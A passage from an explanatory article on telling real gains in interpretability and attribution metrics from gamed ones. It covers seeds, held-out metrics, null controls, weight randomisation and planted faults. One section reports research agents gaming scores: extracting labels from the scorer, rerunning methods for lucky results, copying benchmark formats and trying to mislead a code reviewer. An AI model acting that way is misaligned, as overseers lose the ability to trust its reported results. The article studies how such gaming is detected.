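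distance between two heads = ½ × (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they pass on)

A standard measure called the silhouette score then rates the groups. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5, and a negative score suggests that the head is in the wrong group. The results cover five of the six circuits:

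| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups (average) | Correlation with expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The test clearly separates random groups from the experts' groups. The last column shows whether higher-scoring groups also agree better with the experts. They do for four of the five circuits, but hardly at all for the fifth.

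This score depends only on how the agent groups the heads, so neither memorised nor accurate descriptions can raise it directly. An agent could put every head in the right group and describe all of them wrongly. If developers trained or selected agents on this score, an agent could run the swaps itself and group the heads by distance, which would score well without explaining anything. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

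Another option is to test agents on networks built to contain known circuits, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does. The agent is then less likely to know the answer from a famous paper. But an agent that optimises a method on this kind of test can overfit to it too. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, a researcher describes leaving Claude to improve sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler features. On an artificial model with known features, Claude raised the F1 score for detecting them from 0.88 to 0.97, partly by adapting an algorithm from a 2010 paper the researcher had never heard of. Tests on real language models have so far been inconclusive, and the researcher suspects Claude over-optimised for that one artificial model.

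### Gaming in automated alignment research

Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers show how hard it is to foresee the ways an agent will game a metric. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked teams of Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

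The agents reached a score of 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, they found that the most common answer was often right, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. On coding problems, they ran the code to see if it worked. They tried many random seeds and kept the best. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

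Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on kinds of data that had not been used to develop them. The best method worked on both maths and coding, but the other worked only on maths. A further attempt on a production model improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Harder test questions of the same kind were not enough to expose the shortcuts, because some of the patterns held there too.

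A second team (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) planned for gaming from the start in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents searched for training methods that reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. For each problem, the agents optimised for several benchmarks at once, without access to the test examples, and the team hid another benchmark from them. A monitor checked the code before each run, and another looked for cheating afterwards.

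The top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise. The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent had copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to mislead the code reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its problem. The true number of cheating methods could be higher, because the monitor was the same Claude model as the agents and may have missed some of their tricks.

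In August 2026, another group described catching similar behaviour by copying an agent's conversation partway through a run and asking the copy what it was trying to do. In one run that the researcher in charge had thought went well, the agent explained that the held-out score was mostly noise and that it had submitted more than ten near-identical versions to get a lucky result.

In the group's most successful run, the agents had to plant in a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the top score almost immediately, so the metric could no longer measure improvement. They then designed their own harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The same thing happened when the group repeated the run.

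## Which checks separate a real gain from a gamed one?

No single check reliably separates real gains from gamed ones, but several together can if the two kinds of gain would give different results on them. Suppose real gains pass a check 80% of the time and gamed ones pass it 70% of the time. Someone who started out undecided should then be only 53% confident that a gain is real after it passes. If gamed gains passed only 10% of the time, the figure would be 89%. Passing a second, equally good check would raise it to 98%, but only if that check's mistakes are independent of the first's. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for attribution methods, but it is usually possible to work out what results each kind of gain should give on a check and how the check could mislead.

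### The best of fifty attempts

Some gains are just luck. Suppose a team tries 50 configurations of a method that are all equally good, and each score includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected lead of the winner = 2.25 × 0.01 ≈ 0.022

The winner therefore looks about 0.022 better than it is. With 10 configurations the overestimate is 0.015, and with 1,000 it is 0.032. An equally good method tried in only one configuration would lose by 0.022 on average.

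Rerunning the winner with new random seeds helps separate a real gain, which should persist, from a lucky one, which should shrink towards zero. Five new runs are usually enough, since the noise in their average is only 0.0045. Running every configuration five times before choosing would take 200 extra runs and still overstate the winner's score by 0.010. If the winner happened to suit the test images, the team also needs new images, because new seeds only remove the luck that comes from seeds.

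Testing many things at once causes the same problem. In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they hadn't corrected for the number of regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that experiment, repeats the mistake on purpose with a language model whose weights are random, and finds activity that seems to track the sentiment of film reviews.

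Repeated runs can also show whether attributions are stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in three language models, using 100 resampled versions of each dataset. On average, two circuits for the same task shared 56% of their combined connections. Changing the settings changed the circuits even more. In one case, circuits with 28 and 10 connections shared only three, yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often (19% and 20% of the time). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80%.

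Unstable circuits aren't necessarily gamed, because a model may have several routes to the same answer. The search method can also add noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) changed how the search scores connections and got circuits that were at least as stable as before and about as faithful by the usual measure.

Stability doesn't rule out gaming either. An explanation that highlights every word gets the same excellent sufficiency score with any seed.

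### Metrics that played no part in the optimisation

A held-out metric should usually improve if the attributions have become more accurate, but should stay flat or get worse if the optimiser has exploited a quirk of the metric it was optimising. This test works poorly when the two metrics remove features in the same way. Insertion and deletion with a grey fill both depend on how the classifier reacts to grey patches, so exploiting that reaction may improve both scores.

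A simple model shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose that a method's score on each metric is the sum of its faithfulness, its success at exploiting the shared removal procedure, and some independent noise. Let F, S and N be the variances of these three parts across methods. If the parts are unrelated, then

correlation between the two metrics = (F + S) / (F + S + N)

Two metrics that use the same removal procedure can correlate strongly even when all the methods are equally faithful. If the variance in scores due to that procedure is three times the noise variance, the correlation is still 0.75, and the metrics rank the methods similarly for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. A metric with a different removal procedure, or one that removes nothing, is a much better test.

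A real gain can also fail a held-out check. The held-out metric may measure a different property, as when a method gets better at finding sufficient regions but worse at finding necessary ones, or the metric may be wrong. The metric that Angdembay and colleagues found to rank reasoning backwards did so mainly when the model's answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.333, compared with 0.470, close to chance, when the answer was wrong. Using it as a held-out check on correct answers would tend to penalise real improvements.

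Finally, a metric stops being held out once people use it to choose between methods. If a team tries 50 configurations and picks the one with the best held-out score, luck also inflates that score.

### Do gains on one metric carry over to others?

Researchers can check whether a gain is real or gamed by optimising for each metric in turn and scoring the results on all the others. Sun reports such an experiment in chapter 6 of a 2026 doctoral thesis, but on written reasoning rather than attributions.

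Sun and colleagues used three language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic). They had each model write several chains of reasoning for every question and scored the chains on one faithfulness metric. They then trained each model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

Four of the six metrics alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, replacing it with dots, adding a mistake or paraphrasing it. The fifth compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the reasoning. It was too slow to train on, so it was used only for scoring. The sixth makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step and measures how often its answer changes.

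| Metric used in training | Metrics used for scoring | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four that alter the reasoning | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The other five, on OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | The other five, on LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| One of the four that alter the reasoning | The other three, on OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One of the four that alter the reasoning | The other three, on LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

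Among the four metrics that alter the reasoning, training on one improved another in 67% of cases, compared with about half if the effects were random. A gain on one metric was therefore only a modest sign of a gain on another. Training on the added-mistakes metric made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. One likely reason is that the paraphrasing metric rewards answers that stay the same when the reasoning changes, while the other three reward answers that change.

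Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable metric to train on, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The count of 23 out of 25 excludes one configuration, which they left out because they considered its scores exceptionally poor. Including it makes the count 24 out of 30, the same as on OpenBookQA. The overall rate is then 80%, slightly below the 83% for transfer in the other direction.

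The results only weakly support the idea that metrics with similar procedures rise together. Two of the metrics remove text, one by cutting the reasoning short and the other by replacing it with dots. Training on either one improved the other in 20 of 24 cases. But training on the metrics that add mistakes or paraphrase the reasoning also improved these two scores in 36 of 48 cases, so they may simply be easy to raise.

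Statistical significance alone doesn't show that a gain is real. For Gemma 3 on LogiQA, 43 of 50 changes were statistically significant, but nine of those were declines. In one of the nine, training the model to imitate chains that scored well on the added-mistakes metric lowered its score on that metric.

The researchers also read the chains whose scores had risen most. In eight of them, only the added-mistakes score had risen sharply, and the main change was shorter reasoning, down from an average of 899 characters to 730. With less repetition, a model may recover less often from an inserted mistake. This could raise the score without making the reasoning a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

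A gain that carries over to other metrics is encouraging, but it may reflect a bias the metrics share. Sun treats all six metrics as proxies and doesn't claim to validate any of them. The training also changed the model that the reasoning is supposed to explain, whereas most attribution methods don't change it.

### Scores as the optimisation continues

A team can save its method at several points during optimisation and plot the training metric and a held-out metric at each one. Both should rise and then level off if the gain is real, but if it is gamed, the training metric keeps rising while the held-out metric stalls or falls.

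*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows this pattern in language models trained on legal questions with a reward based on surface features of the answers. Across checkpoints at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell. By the end, accuracy had dropped on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine. Much of this drop occurred because the model stopped giving answers in the required format, so it doesn't measure how much legal knowledge the model lost.

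The researchers also had a second score meant to detect excessive reliance on surface features. Before training, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. After training, nearly every answer scored about 0.99 and nearly all were wrong, so the score could no longer be used to distinguish good answers from bad ones. A diagnostic that works on ordinary outputs may therefore fail on optimised ones.

A curve like this is more informative than a final score because it can show when the problem starts. But it can't reveal a flaw that both metrics share, and it may not show a shortcut that the optimiser found before the first checkpoint. A falling held-out score can be harmless if the method is specialising in a property that the held-out metric doesn't measure. A team that stops where the held-out score peaks has tuned on that score, so it needs another metric for the final result.

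### Cases where there is nothing to find

Null controls, such as the black-image test for masks and the nonsense pronoun task for circuits, test a method where there is nothing to find. The method should report no evidence, but it may still score well if it can create evidence itself.

To test a result properly, researchers need to run the whole method on many null cases. If B of them give scores and k of those are at least as high as the real one, then

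p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 null cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 randomised copies of the language model BERT to test probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but that comparison alone would have been misleading, because none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. This is presumably because a random network still passes on which words a review contains.

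A random network isn't always a good null control for attribution. Its output still depends on its input, so a faithful method should find the pixels that affect it. A high insertion score on such a network therefore isn't evidence of gaming. Better null controls include a model whose output never changes and a feature that the model provably ignores.

As the black-image test illustrated, a method can pass a null control almost by design, and a method that fails one may still not invent evidence when real evidence is available. These limits suggest treating null controls as a minimum requirement. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes a way to read concepts from a model's neurons, uses nine checks. If either of the two null controls fails, researchers shouldn't interpret the results, while a failure on any of the other seven checks only limits what researchers may claim.

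*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) combines a null control with repeated runs. An AI agent analyses a dataset many times and rates how strongly the data support a "yes" to the research question, from 0 to 100. The first check is whether its average rating is above 50, and the second is whether its ratings on real data differ from those on noise. An agent that gives every dataset the same high rating would pass only the first check, while one that rates real data at 40 and noise at 10 would pass only the second.

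### Randomising the network's weights

An attribution should change if the network it explains loses everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and comparing the attribution maps before and after. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using a classifier.

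The result can depend on how the researchers compare the maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the rankings of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when they included the sign of each score, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results depend on how the weights are randomised.

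In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failures like these may come from the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and a faithful method would then give similar maps for both. They built a new task from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network. The plain gradient did the same, so the test did not favor either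 method.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a useless method can get the best score. A common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

(2 × covariance of A and B + c) / (variance of A + variance of B + c)

where c is a small constant. If a method outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is close to zero too. The test counts this as a perfect pass.

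They also explain why a faithful map might not change much when researchers randomise only the upper layers. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the patch can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do, so the map should still leave it out. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, which can carry much of the original signal past a randomised layer.

Guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with blur. That doesn't show which test was right, since covering parts of an image has its own problems.

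The test is even less informative for many learned methods. Each step of optimising a mask depends on the network, so the mask should change when the weights do, whether it was finding evidence or exploiting the network's quirks. A trained explainer that receives only the image will produce the same map until someone retrains it for the randomised network. Retraining it is a useful check, because if the explainer still outlines the same object, it is probably not showing what the original network had learned.

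### Removing parts of the method

A method ablation shows which part of a method produces its gain. Suppose a new mask optimiser is based on a better theory of importance, but also runs the model ten times as often as competing methods and uses semi-transparent masks. If the theory is responsible for the gain, most of it should remain when the optimiser is limited to the same number of runs as the other methods and must show or hide each region completely. If the gain disappears when semi-transparent masks are not allowed, the optimiser may have been using them to draw patterns.

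Two parts of a method can do the same job, like the two words of praise in the film review, so removing them one at a time may make both look useless. Removing a part can also leave the remaining settings badly tuned, so a fair comparison requires retuning them.

The choice of score matters most in an ablation. If the score is the training metric, a part that helps the method game that metric will look valuable. Researchers should therefore score ablations on a held-out metric as well.

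### Finding a planted fault

Developers want attributions partly to find faults in models, so one direct check is whether the new method helps them do that. Researchers plant faults in several models, such as reliance on a watermark, and ask engineers to find them using the old method, the new one or random maps. If the new method is better at showing what models use, the engineers should find more faults with it than with the old one, or find them faster. If its gain is gamed, they should do about as well with either method.

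This test doesn't depend on how a model reacts to missing features. But, as with other tests that use planted features, success may not carry over to subtler faults. A faithful method can also fail the test if its maps are hard to read. The engineers shouldn't know which method they are using, or their expectations could affect how hard they look.

If researchers score the maps automatically, they need to choose the scoring rule carefully, because some rules can rate a blank map above a useful one. Suppose a watermark covers 2% of an image, and a map's error is its average distance from a perfect map that gives 1 to the watermark and 0 to everything else. A blank map has an error of 0.02. A map that gives 1 to the watermark and 0.05 to every other pixel has a larger error, 0.049, even though it correctly highlights the watermark.

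### An invented comparison

Suppose two new mask optimisers, Alder and Birch, both raise insertion AUC from 0.55 to 0.75 on the same image classifier. Each is the best of 50 configurations, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.01. All the results below are invented:

| Check | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion gain after rerunning the winner with new seeds | +0.18 | +0.18 |
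| Insertion gain with a blurred fill instead of grey | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Does the map change when the weights are randomised? | Yes | Yes |
| Insertion gain without semi-transparent masks | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| Black images turned into a requested class | 2% | 91% |
| Gain on a held-out metric with realistic replacements, after 100 → 1,000 steps | +0.05 → +0.08 | +0.04 → −0.01 |
| Planted faults found, out of 40 (14 with the old method) | 25 | 15 |

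The first three checks don't separate the two methods. The reruns show that luck accounts for only about 0.02 of either gain. The blurred fill tests whether the gain depends on the grey fill, but Birch's patterns work with both. Both methods' maps change with the weights because both methods optimise against the network.

The other four results all favour Alder. Birch's developers could object to each: black images are unlike photographs, all-or-nothing masks are harder to optimise, the model that generates the replacements may be faulty, and the engineers may have found Birch's maps hard to read. But these objections are largely independent, and all four would have to be right for Birch's gain to be as real as Alder's.

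Alder's gain may still be partly gamed, because its lead shrank without semi-transparent masks and the planted faults may have been easy to find. The two metrics have different scales, so the held-out gain of 0.08 doesn't mean that 40% of the original 0.20 gain was real.

Each check catches some failures and misses others:

| Check | Failure caught | Failure missed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated seeds | Lucky winners and unstable attributions | Shortcuts that work every time |
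| Held-out metric | Exploiting the quirks of one metric | Flaws that both metrics share |
| Gain transfer | Gains limited to the metric used in training | Biases common to all the metrics |
| Curve of both scores | Optimisation that continues after it has stopped helping | Shortcuts found before the first checkpoint |
| Null control | Inventing evidence where there is none | Picking the wrong evidence on real inputs |
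| Parameter randomisation | Maps that depend only on the image | Random noise, and masks that exploit the network |
| Method ablation | Gains from extra computation or freedom instead of the claimed improvement | Parts that help the method cheat, if scored only on the training metric |
| Planted fault | Maps that don't help people find a known problem | Mistakes about weaker or overlapping evidence |
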